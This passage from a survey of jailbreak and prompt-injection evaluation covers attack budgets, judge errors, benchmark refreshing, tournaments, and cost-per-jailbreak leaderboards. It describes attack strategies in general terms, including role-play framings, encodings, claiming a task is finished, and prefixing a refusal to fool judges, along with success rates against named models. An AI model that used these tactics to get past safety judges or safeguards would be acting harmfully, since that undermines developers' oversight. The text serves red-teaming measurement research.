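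The same study found that keeping old turns in the conversation can make an attack less effective. X-Teaming reached 13.8% of goals on GPT-5.6 Luna in five turns. Five more turns raised this to 22.0% when the attacker kept the whole conversation, and to 33.9% when it returned to its best point and kept only the messages needed to get there. Finding those messages takes extra queries to the target, which are not included in the five additional turns.

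Resampling probably explains much of multi-turn success, but not all of it. Whether an attack succeeded through skill or luck matters more for understanding why a defense fails and how to repair it than for deciding whether the defense is adequate, because an attacker who can easily retry benefits either way.

### Equal attempts are not equal budgets

Giving every attacker the same number of attempts does not make a comparison fair. According to *TRACE* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, three attempts allow up to 21 turns for X-Teaming and 30 for Crescendo, and both use all three attempts even if the first succeeds. ActorAttack and Foot-In-The-Door stop at the first success.

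The compute needed for one attempt also varies widely. *AutoPI* (2026), which introduces a prompt-injection attacker, reports that two GPUs produced about 100 of its attempts per minute but only about 2 from a rival, PIMiner. *AutoPI* therefore gave the attackers equal budgets, measured in tokens generated by the models. PIMiner used up its budget after about 32 attempts, partly because its attempts became longer. CtH, a trained attacker, got 41 attempts if a share of its training counted against its budget, but had room for 100 if training didn't count.

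The best unit for measuring an attack budget depends on the purpose. The number of queries matters most if the developer limits or monitors them, while money and computing time matter more to an attacker with many accounts. How much of the attacker's training to count in the budget depends on how many targets the attacker will face.

### How judges distort the score

Let $\alpha$ now be the true ASR for single attempts, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected reported score as

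$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

They give an example in which two targets both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge classifies about 80% of each target's replies correctly. For the first target, the judge flags 90% of the harmful replies and 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured ASR is 60%. For the second, it flags 76% and 16%, so the measured ASR is 46%. The second target looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

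*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured such errors on 596 human-labeled replies. The HarmBench classifier, which was trained for this task, flagged 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose models given a grading instruction flagged between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. Larger models or better instructions might do much better.

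Judges can also react to how a reply is presented. Gao put a sentence of refusal in front of harmful text and left the text unchanged. This reversed between 39% and 88% of the three general-purpose judges' correct verdicts, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. A defense that makes a model apologize before complying could therefore get a low ASR without preventing any harm. But with access to the classifier's internals, Gao found text that reversed its verdict in 21 of 30 cases.

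*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse accuracy in a larger study of 6,642 human-labeled replies from five attacks on four open models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four specialized judges, including the HarmBench classifier, did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on replies to plain harmful requests was as low as 45% when the target was Llama 3.1 8B.

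The two studies disagree less than it seems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labeled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. Its accuracy figures therefore apply to flagged replies, not to a whole test run. Those replies matter most for a high ASR, because evaluators count an attack as successful only when a judge flags a reply.

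Repeated attempts make false alarms much more damaging. Suppose a target never gives a harmful reply, and the judge wrongly flags one reply in a thousand. With independent errors, an attacker that makes 1,000 attempts per goal will appear to reach

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

of its goals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls this judge hacking, and found that it strongly affected Best-of-N attacks, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the attacks tested. After multiplying each ASR by the share of flagged replies that people considered harmful, it had the lowest.

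Some attacks use the judge's score to choose or train their next attempt. This may favor attempts that fool the judge instead of breaking the target, even if nobody intended it. Attackers can also write text to manipulate a judge on purpose. Li and colleagues, who studied judges on general tasks, used optimized text and long suffixes to change the verdicts of a commercial judge on Alibaba Cloud.

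Using a second judge to check the final results helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found harmful requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. This is another reason to treat the strict *MT-JailBench* scores with care. A judge may also give higher scores to the attack it was introduced with. The ASR on Foot-In-The-Door's conversations was less than half as high with Chain of Attack's judge as with Foot-In-The-Door's own.

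*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as both targets and judges. A trained attacker, which did not see the judges' scores, pursued five goals against each model, with one conversation of up to ten rounds per goal. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. All three judges agreed on those four cases, and most disagreements were about whether a refusal was firm or soft. This agreement is encouraging but does not establish that the judges were right. Each model also graded its own replies, and the sample was too small to measure any resulting bias.

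The attacker's failures pushed the score in the other direction. It refused to write an attack in three rounds, all against Gemini, so Gemini faced fewer attacks than the other two. A longer budget also does not help if the attacker stops attacking, as happened in earlier trials with up to 30 turns, where it gradually drifted from its goal and began thanking the target for its insights.

### How little a small sample can rule out

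If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. Ten failures leave room for a rate of 26%, 30 failures for 10%, and 100 failures for 3%. A two-sided interval gives slightly higher limits, which is why *Depth, Not Breadth* puts the upper limit at 3.6% in a case with no successes. Some common ways of calculating an interval, such as resampling the data, would give a range from 0% to 0% there, which is plainly too confident.

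Even a low attack success rate can matter if the attacker can retry. Suppose a tester makes one attempt at each of 100 goals and none succeeds. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, which this result does not rule out, 50 independent attempts per goal will achieve about 78% of the goals.

Repeating attempts on the same few goals does not solve the problem. A test with 10 goals and 30 attempts per goal has 300 attempts, but it provides little evidence about other goals. Positive results from small samples are also uncertain. In *ADVERSA*, four jailbreaks in 15 conversations give a rate of 26.7%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 55%.

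### The case for fixed attack sets

Replay is repeatable, needs few resources, and avoids several of these problems. It doesn't depend on an attacker model that might refuse or lose track of its goal, and with one attempt per dialogue, false alarms have few opportunities to accumulate.

Replay is particularly good at detecting regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work. Suppose 5 of 500 recorded dialogues succeed before an update and 15 succeed afterwards. Comparing them one by one might show that 12 dialogues newly succeed and 2 no longer do. If the update made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time. Since a target's replies vary, it is worth rerunning the 12 dialogues several times before reading them to find out what changed.

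*AgentSecBench* (2026), a security test for AI agents, also justifies fixed attacks as fairer. It argues that a comparison means nothing if one defense faces a stronger attack than another, so it gives every defense the same task. Each attack has a matching harmless version, which reveals defenses that succeed by refusing everything. The test does not cover adaptive multi-turn attackers.

This argument is sound for measuring how defenses respond to one particular attack, but weaker for security in general, because the same text can be a strong attack on one target and a poor one on another. An adaptive test can also be fair, by giving every defense the same attacker, goals and budget. A fixed set is therefore best used as a quick test that a defense must pass before the adaptive test, which takes more resources.

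### What an adaptive evaluation must disclose

Readers can interpret an adaptive ASR only if they know how the evaluators produced it. Ulurmak and Kurban call for attempt budgets that evaluators set in advance and for comparisons tied to exact model versions. Together with the problems described above, this suggests the following minimum:

- The target's exact version, date, settings and system prompt, and any filters around it.
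- The attacker model and its instructions, what it knew about the defense, whether it saw the judge's scores, and what each side remembered between attempts.
- The limits on turns, retries, restarts and total queries, the cost in tokens or money, and whether that includes training.
- Whether the ASR counts attempts or goals, how it grew with the budget, and the number of successes and trials behind each percentage.
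- The list of goals, with a check that an answer to each would really be harmful.
- The judge and its instructions, with its error rates on human-labeled replies, separately for each target and attack.
- The rounds lost because the attacker refused, lost track of its goal or crashed.
- Results for plain resampling with the same budget, and for the same target without the added defense.

Evaluators should also keep a record of every attempt, and share it privately with other researchers if it is too dangerous to publish. Chouldechova and colleagues found that mismatched comparisons are often impossible to correct afterwards without such detailed records. Another team can use the records to apply a stricter judge or a smaller budget without repeating the attack.

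## How can a multi-turn benchmark be refreshed?

Testers can refresh a multi-turn benchmark by having attacker models write new dialogues, by running tournaments in which attackers and defenders both change, or by paying people to keep attacking current models. Each approach can produce attacks that work on newer targets, but none guarantees new kinds of attack. A refreshed benchmark also starts to go out of date as soon as its makers publish it.

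### Dynabench and the limits of repeated rounds

The idea of renewing a test against current models predates chatbots. In September 2020, Facebook launched Dynabench, a website where people wrote test items for ordinary language tasks while a current model tried to answer them. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) defines a good item as one that the model gets wrong but another person gets right. The second person's answer is meant to screen out items that are merely confusing. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) argued that how easily people fool a model measures its quality better than a static benchmark does. The platform later moved to the industry consortium MLCommons, which counted more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 contributed examples.

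Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether such rounds keep producing better models. In their theory, developers train a classifier $h_t$ that gets at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the current data $D_t$ wrong. Annotators then find all the real cases on which $h_t$ fails, called $E_t$ here, and the organizers mix these into the data for the next round:

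$$D_{t+1} = \text{mix}(D_0, E_0, E_1, \dots, E_t).$$

The final answer is a majority vote among the classifiers from all rounds. If the starting data resemble the real cases, three rounds reduce an error of $\varepsilon$ to the order of $\varepsilon^2$. An error of 5% would fall to about 0.25%, ignoring a constant factor.

Further rounds may not help. For any number of rounds, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the error stays at or above $\varepsilon^2/8$. This happens because the classifier can forget older data as each older part becomes a smaller share of the total. Once there are 20 equal parts, a classifier can get one of them entirely wrong and still meet a 5% limit on overall error. In simulations on CIFAR-10 and on a set of sentence pairs, the error also levelled off above zero, although zero was attainable. A layered design, which treats the whole three-round process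 as one step of a larger loop, reduces the error to the order of $\varepsilon^3$ but needs nine rounds of data collection.

Wrong labels make the problem worse. If annotators label some cases at random, no classifier can learn them, so they reappear in every round as apparent failures. Shirali and colleagues prove that such cases can come to make up a substantial share of the benchmark.

The theory concerns classifiers trained on the collected data, and it doesn't imply that a safety test stops being informative after three rounds. But both problems can arise when developers train defenses on a refreshed benchmark. A defense may lose its resistance to old attacks as it learns to resist new ones, so the old attacks are worth keeping. A loop that keeps every attack the judge labels a success will also keep those the judge labeled wrongly.

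### Regenerating the dialogues

Song and colleagues built *MultiBreak* with attacker models in place of human annotators. They combined 14 existing datasets, removed near-duplicates and items that were not really harmful, and were left with 3,010 harmful goals and 2,201 multi-turn dialogues. The loop then ran as follows:

1. Three attacker models, fine-tuned on the dialogues that had worked so far, wrote scripts of two to six turns for each goal that still lacked a successful attack.
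2. Four open models answered the scripts, and two model judges assessed the answers. A simple program discarded scripts that met with a refusal.
3. A script passed if at least 75% of the verdicts counted it as successful and it stayed close in meaning to the goal.
4. Another model rewrote scripts on which the verdicts were divided, and the rewritten versions that passed were kept too.
5. The successful scripts joined the training data, their goals left the pool, and the attackers trained again.

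The initial dialogues had an attack success rate (ASR) of 10.8% per attempt on Llama 3.1 8B, as judged by Llama Guard. One attacker passed 50% against a Qwen2.5 model within five rounds. The finished set has 10,389 dialogues for 2,665 distinct goals, compared with 406 in MHJ.

Song and colleagues later reran the loop for three rounds with gpt-oss-20b as the only practice target. This produced the 880 dialogues that they also tried on GPT-5. The table shows the share of single attempts that each of the two judges counted as successful.

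| Attack set | GPT-4.1-mini, Llama Guard | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5, Llama Guard | GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CoSafe* | 1.9% | 55.2% | 0.6% | 51.9% |
| MHJ | 40.2% | 70.1% | 8.7% | 42.2% |
| *SafeDialBench* | 7.8% | 63.9% | 1.0% | 43.4% |
| *Red Queen* | 6.2% | 58.2% | 0.9% | 51.1% |
| *MultiBreak* (880 newer dialogues for GPT-5) | 74.8% | 80.4% | 32.4% | 54.9% |

By Llama Guard's scoring, the older sets had almost stopped working on GPT-5, and the refreshed dialogues beat the best of them by 24 percentage points. When GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, all the older sets still succeeded at least 42% of the time, and the refresh gained 3 points. Whether a maintainer replaces the old sets could therefore depend on which model's scores they trust.

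The judge that agrees more often with human labels varies by the model being tested. On a sample of *MultiBreak* replies from GPT-4.1-mini, people agreed with the GPT judge 91% of the time and with Llama Guard 79% of the time. On replies from a small DeepSeek model, they agreed with the GPT judge 13% of the time and with Llama Guard 77% of the time.

The same two judges had also selected the dialogues, which may have favoured attacks that exploit their errors. A newer judge, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, had no part in the selection. Under this judge, an older set scored slightly higher than *MultiBreak* on three of five targets, including GPT-4.1-mini (60.4% against 59.3%). This fits the theory of label noise, which suggests that the loop would keep some dialogues its judges had misjudged.

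Selection also changed the mix of subjects. Requests for risky medical, legal or financial advice grew from 8% of the goals to 25% of the finished dialogues, while fraud shrank from 20% to 9%. Song and colleagues attribute such shifts to some subjects being easier to attack than others. If a benchmark drifts towards easier subjects, ASR will rise even if the attacks on each subject are no better than before, so maintainers should fix the share of each subject in advance.

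Some of the high ASR also comes from discarding failures. When Song and colleagues gave the finished attackers 50 unfamiliar goals and kept every result, dialogues of two to six turns succeeded 15% to 21% of the time on three small models. The published dialogues succeeded more often on all three models, whichever judge scored them. The unfamiliar goals may have been harder, since direct requests for them succeeded only 8% to 14% of the time.

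The loop can run again whenever new models appear, but the published dialogues are a fixed set like any other. The comparison on GPT-5 leaves out the original 10,389 dialogues, so it doesn't show how much better the newer dialogues are than the release they would replace.

### A benchmark that can be rebuilt

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the procedure that builds a benchmark and replacing the attacks in it. Their multi-turn version starts from 200 HarmBench goals and runs four existing attack methods against four small open models. It then selects 500 of the resulting attacks, first taking the one that beats the most models for each goal, then filling the remaining places with the others that beat the most models. Anyone can add a new model or attack method and run the procedure again.

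The new set's average ASR per attempt was 78.1% on ten models that weren't used to build it, compared with 32.5% for a sample of *CoSafe*. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each set distinguishes between models by counting the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. This was true of 80% of pairs on the new set and 53% on *CoSafe*.

A higher ASR doesn't always make a better test. In the single-turn version, selecting attacks only for success gave an ASR of 81.8% and separated 71% of the pairs, while a selection balanced across goals gave 73.3% and separated 84%. When nearly every attack works on every model, the test is as saturated as one where no attack works. In the multi-turn version, however, the selection with the highest ASR also separated the most pairs.

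Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the single-turn set without reusing any of its prompts. The rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.822, meaning only 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order. This suggests that the attacks can be replaced while largely preserving the models' safety ranking. But the old and new sets came from the same goals and attack methods, so they would share any weakness of those methods, such as being unable to produce certain attacks, and a stable ranking would not reveal it.

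*DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) stores 1,986 single-step attacks on AI agents, across 349 simulated environments, instead of whole dialogues. During the test, a planning program chooses the next step based on what the agent has revealed so far, fills in details such as a customer number found earlier, and backtracks if a step fails. Language models judged that more than 68% of the long attacks succeeded against 12 agents.

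Assembling the attack live lets each message fit the target's replies, and a refresh only has to replace the steps that no longer work. However, the planner can only use steps in the library, so this design also misses some attacks.

### When new attacks repeat old ones

In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that AI agents retrained on a larger collection of injection attacks became easier to hijack. In *PIPETTE*, the study behind the report, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two attacker-training methods, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

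He and colleagues then trained the target on each collection, either with reinforcement learning or by imitating the correct actions, and attacked each trained version with three unfamiliar methods. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful method hijacked.

| Target and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
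| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons, but only one difference exceeds two tasks. If the tasks were independent, even a split as wide as 19 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten. On Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks). The study shows that more successful attacks don't guarantee a better defense. It doesn't suggest that training on attacks is worse than not training, since both columns show trained targets.

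He and colleagues suspected that both attackers kept reusing a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a small dictionary of strategies. Another model rated from 0 to 1 how fully that dictionary explained a set of unfamiliar attacks.

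If an attacker kept finding new strategies, its dictionary should have explained a growing share of the unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two measurements. Both methods reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their attacker earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

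PIPETTE rewards an attack $d$ for using a strategy that is missing from the current dictionary $D$:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \text{success}(d) \times \left(1 - \text{explained}(D, d)\right).$$

Success is scored as 1 or 0, so a strange attack that fails gets no reward. The program periodically rebuilds the dictionary and keeps the older strategies in it, which stops the attacker from returning to them for an easy reward. With this method, the score on unfamiliar attacks rose to about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

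After training, attackers that could rewrite their injections about 250 times hijacked at most 10% of the test tasks on any of the three models. PIPETTE also changed how the agents learn from the attacks, so this result alone doesn't show how much the variety contributed.

Other work also supports varying the attacks. While developing RETA, He and colleagues found that two repeated injection types weakened a defense. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a reward for variety slightly lowered success on familiar tests and raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, though, the same reward made training collapse completely, so maintainers can't assume that rewarding variety will work.

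Repetition matters for measurement as well as for training. *AutoPI* puts this as an inequality. Let $C$ be all the classes of attack technique, $S$ the classes that a test includes, and $R_c$ the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the best attacker limited to class $c$. Then

$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in C} R_c,$$

so a test that leaves out the most effective class overstates robustness, however hard it tries the others. *AutoPI* cites a striking case in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker was free to use that technique and evidently didn't use it enough.

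*AutoPI* tries every entry in a published list of 132 techniques and reports how many broader technique groups produced a success. On Qwen3.6-35B, it succeeded with more than 90% of the groups, while no rival method exceeded 65%. One rival still achieved a higher attack success rate (ASR) per scenario at equal cost, so a refreshed benchmark should report both group coverage and ASR. A list of known techniques still can't cover those that nobody has discovered.

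### Tournaments between attackers and defenders

A tournament keeps producing new attacks because the defenders keep changing. In the 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge, some university teams built attack bots and others built coding assistants. The bots tried over several turns to get unsafe help from the assistants, and both sides could improve their systems between tournaments. The open competition around gpt-oss-20b worked similarly.

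*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) introduces a general platform for such contests. In each round, an attack program sends a message, and a defense program blocks it, rewrites it or lets it through. The target replies, the defense may filter the reply, and a judge scores the exchange. The programs connect through a simple web interface, so teams can compete without revealing their code or model weights. The target remembers recent rounds, which makes multi-turn attacks possible.

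The platform addresses two of the scoring problems in adaptive tests. Shen and colleagues plant invented secrets, such as account numbers, in the target so that the platform can check a supposed leak against a known list. When the defense blocks an attack, the target still produces a hidden answer, and the judge scores it to distinguish a dangerous attack that the defense caught from one that would have failed anyway.

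The platform also records whether the defense or the target stopped each attack. In one 30-round run, the target refused all 30 attacks unaided, so a deliberately minimal defense had a perfect defense rate without blocking anything, and an ordinary leaderboard would have given it a perfect score.

Shen and colleagues tested two defenses, each with a large and a small underlying model, against one attacker. The table shows the share of rounds the attacker won against three of the targets.

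| Defense | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage filter, large model | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Three-stage filter, small model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimal filter, large model | 4.4% | 0% | 63.3% |
| Minimal filter, small model | 13.3% | 0% | 70.0% |

The weakest defense lost no rounds on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% of them on Ministral 3B. A tournament that used only Gemini would show barely any difference between the four defenses, so organizers need at least one target that is easy to break. They also need repeated runs, because three runs of the weakest defense on GPT-4o gave loss rates of 20%, 0% and 20%, and the figures for Gemini and Ministral each come from a single run. The platform didn't record which model served as the target, so Shen and colleagues had to infer it later from request logs.

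ACEA can send each side hints drawn from earlier rounds, so both can adapt without retraining. The experiments had this feature on throughout and used only one attacker, so they don't show whether the hints improved the attacks or kept the contest from going stale.

Attackers and defenders that train together may also adapt to each other and to little else. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), an attacker trained alongside a defender came to use only a few ways of framing its requests, which may be why the defender had trouble with other kinds of jailbreak. Methods that encouraged varied wording didn't fix the problem. The paper suggests training against a more diverse pool of defenders. An open tournament offers something similar if its entrants use different methods.

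### Continuing human contests

People can supply attacks that no generator would write. The security company Gray Swan has run a public contest site called the Arena since September 2024, where participants win money for getting models to break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a redesign that launched on October 20, 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the redesigned site's first large competition, which offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections against AI agents. New attack scenarios appeared each week until November 2.

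The weekly scenarios and the move from chatbots to agents are both forms of refresh. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first competition participants jailbroke some open models within minutes, and that skilled participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust. Setting up an attack on an agent also takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson said fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

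If skilled attackers leave, the number of successful attacks falls even though the models are no safer. Fredrikson said the Arena's community, about 15,000 people based on its chat channel membership, had held steady only because the company worked to keep it engaged. The redesigned site includes beginner challenges and training certificates. Organizers could measure changes in the crowd by including an old, unchanged model in every contest. If the attack success rate on that model drops, the attackers have probably become weaker or less interested.

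The public Arena uses models with their safeguards in place. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes using models without safeguards. Vetted participants in these contests sign nondisclosure agreements. Secrecy keeps effective attacks away from criminals and out of training data, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the attacks were varied, the judge was accurate and the attackers were skilled. Outside checks are more valuable because Gray Swan earns money from the developers whose models it tests. Kahn's account of the Arena relies largely on what Fredrikson said.

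Publishing the attacks is also risky, since anyone can use them against a model that is still vulnerable. As a partial compromise, Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that worked on an open model but on none of the closed ones. *Jailbreak Distillation* describes the risk of releasing its code as small because the attack methods were already public. That is reasonable for the methods, but a ready-made list of the attacks that work on the most models saves an attacker some effort.

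### A worked refresh cycle

The following example and its numbers are invented to show the steps. A year-old benchmark has 200 harmful goals with three dialogues for each, or 600 dialogues in total. Its maintainers want to test three current commercial models. They also keep a reference model that they never update, which is the open model against which most of the dialogues were recorded.

The maintainers first replay every dialogue five times on all four models, because one attempt could fail by chance. The 180 dialogues that still work on at least one current model stay in the scored set. Another 300 work only on the reference model. The maintainers keep 100 of these as a separate regression test, chosen to cover every subject, and archive the other 200. They delete the 120 that no longer work on any model, most of which probably succeeded by luck the first time.

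Next, three attacker models from different developers and a small group of people attack the current models live, pursuing the same 200 goals. They produce 900 apparent successes:

- Human reviewers reject 150 because the replies aren't harmful.
- The maintainers replay the other 750 and drop 180 that rarely work again.
- They group the remaining 570 by strategy and remove 150 that are close copies of others, which leaves 420.

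With the 180 survivors, the new attacks bring the scored set back to 600 dialogues. The maintainers choose among the close copies so that each goal again has three dialogues and the mix of subjects stays the same. They then run the final set again and report those scores, because the runs they used to select the attacks would overstate the ASR.

The maintainers then split the 420 new dialogues at random into a public half and a private half so they can check later models for contamination. To answer the objection about secrecy, they publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the private file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A few outside researchers inspect the file under a confidentiality agreement, and everyone else can check it against the fingerprint when the maintainers release it at the next refresh. Dialogues that would give real help with a serious weapon stay private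 permanently.

| Part of the benchmark | Number | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Old dialogues that still work on current models | 180 | Stay public and in the scored set |
| Old dialogues that work only on the reference model | 300 | 100 become a regression test, 200 go to the archive |
| Old dialogues that no longer work on any model | 120 | Deleted |
| New dialogues, public half | 210 | Published at once |
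| New dialogues, private half | 210 | Held back until the next refresh |

Testing a commercial model exposes the private half to the model's developer, so the maintainers run that half only once on each new model version and then assume the developer knows it.

Finally, they test last year's models on the new set and attack every current model live with the same attackers and budget. Suppose the static-to-adaptive gap is 15 points just after the refresh. If it is 35 points on later models six months later, the 600 dialogues are already out of date, and the maintainers should start the next cycle before the year ends.

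## What do evaluators report now, and can scores be compared over time?

Evaluators in late 2026 report success rates for fixed attacks, success rates for live attackers allowed many attempts, and the money or time needed to break a model. These scores can be used to rank models tested together, but comparing this year's score with last year's is much harder because the attacks have usually changed along with the models. To separate the effects of those two changes, evaluators have to run the old attacks on the new models and the new attacks on the old ones.

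### Anthropic's system cards

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's cards include tests with both fixed attacks and live attackers, for harmful requests and for prompt injection. For prompt injection, the Claude Opus 4.6 card lists an external benchmark and tests in which adaptive attackers target the model as it writes code, operates a computer or browses the web. Anthropic ran the tests itself except where the card names an outside tester, and the results apply to the released version unless the card states otherwise.

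Gray Swan supplies both kinds of injection test, a benchmark and an adaptive attacker, according to *Gray Swan*, a page of outside notes on the evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. The company maintains the 19-scenario benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute. Its adaptive attacker, Shade, gets up to 200 attempts to refine an attack on a coding task.

Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The meaning of the 0.41% depends on whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.41% chance of success, 200 attempts would break about 56% of scenarios. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios broken after all 200 attempts, the attacker failed in more than 99% of them.

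In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected grading errors in the benchmark during the Mythos Preview evaluation, so a score published before the correction may differ from a later one even if the model and the attacks are the same.

In the September card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn testing. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentator's review of the card, notes better resistance to indirect prompt injection. But if the Claude model playing the user also improved between releases, Mythos 5.1 could have improved in multi-turn testing without its score changing.

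### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks models by how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe how the test works. They gathered 67 building blocks, such as role-play framings and text encodings, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined these into 1,000 random attacks, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500. Each attack went through up to three stages:

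1. The attack faced eight requests in each domain, and continued in the domains where it worked on at least half.
2. It faced 24 new requests in each remaining domain, and again had to work on at least half.
3. It faced all 72 requests in the domain, and counted as universal if it worked on at least 54.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
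|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Someone with the red teamer's experience would probably pay less, since 77% of the expert attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

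FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the $58 attack extracts harmful information in every domain. That claim is stronger than the test supports, because an attack counts if it is universal in just one domain, and no attack was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable. This attacker tries candidates in random order, screens each on 8 requests, and tests the promising ones on 103. With some symbols simplified, the formula is

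$$\text{cost} = c \times \left[8 + s\,(103 - 8)\right] \times \frac{n}{W} \times r.$$

Here $c$ is the average price of a query, $s$ the share of candidates that pass the screen, and $n$ the number of candidates. $W$ is the number of candidates expected to pass both tests, so the attacker works through $n/W$ candidates to find one that does. The factor $r$ is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and grows if many are variations on one idea, because ten near-copies are harder to find than ten separate weaknesses.

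If each query costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, one in 20 candidates is a reliable jailbreak and $r = 1.5$, the cost is about $26. These values are invented. The table shows the actual estimates, including those for an attacker who skips the screen and runs the full test on every candidate.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, screened | Grok 4.5, unscreened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unscreened |
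|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method. For cyber attacks on Grok 4.5, the simple average in the announcement is $24, while this table gives $206 or $954. Timm and colleagues varied the settings and found that the models stayed in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

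### What the estimate leaves out

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, so an attacker would expect to try at least 333 to find one that works. The bound therefore depends on how many candidates the testers tried. Twice as many failures without a success would roughly double the bound for the same model. Every model and domain without a success has the same $14,200 bound, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is safer.

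The bound also applies only to attackers who search this pool. All 1,500 attacks existed before the test, and any follow-up message was scripted, so the leaderboard uses a fixed attack set. The set is recent and its attacks still work against two leading models, so it is much more informative than an old benchmark. But Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adapt to the target, mainly because of their cost, and they acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. An adaptive attacker might therefore break Fable 5 for less than $14,000, or fail after spending far more.

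The estimate includes what the attacker spends on queries, but not the labour of building the toolkit or the risk that a developer notices and closes the account. It also leaves out sharing, since anyone can use a published universal jailbreak for the price of a query.

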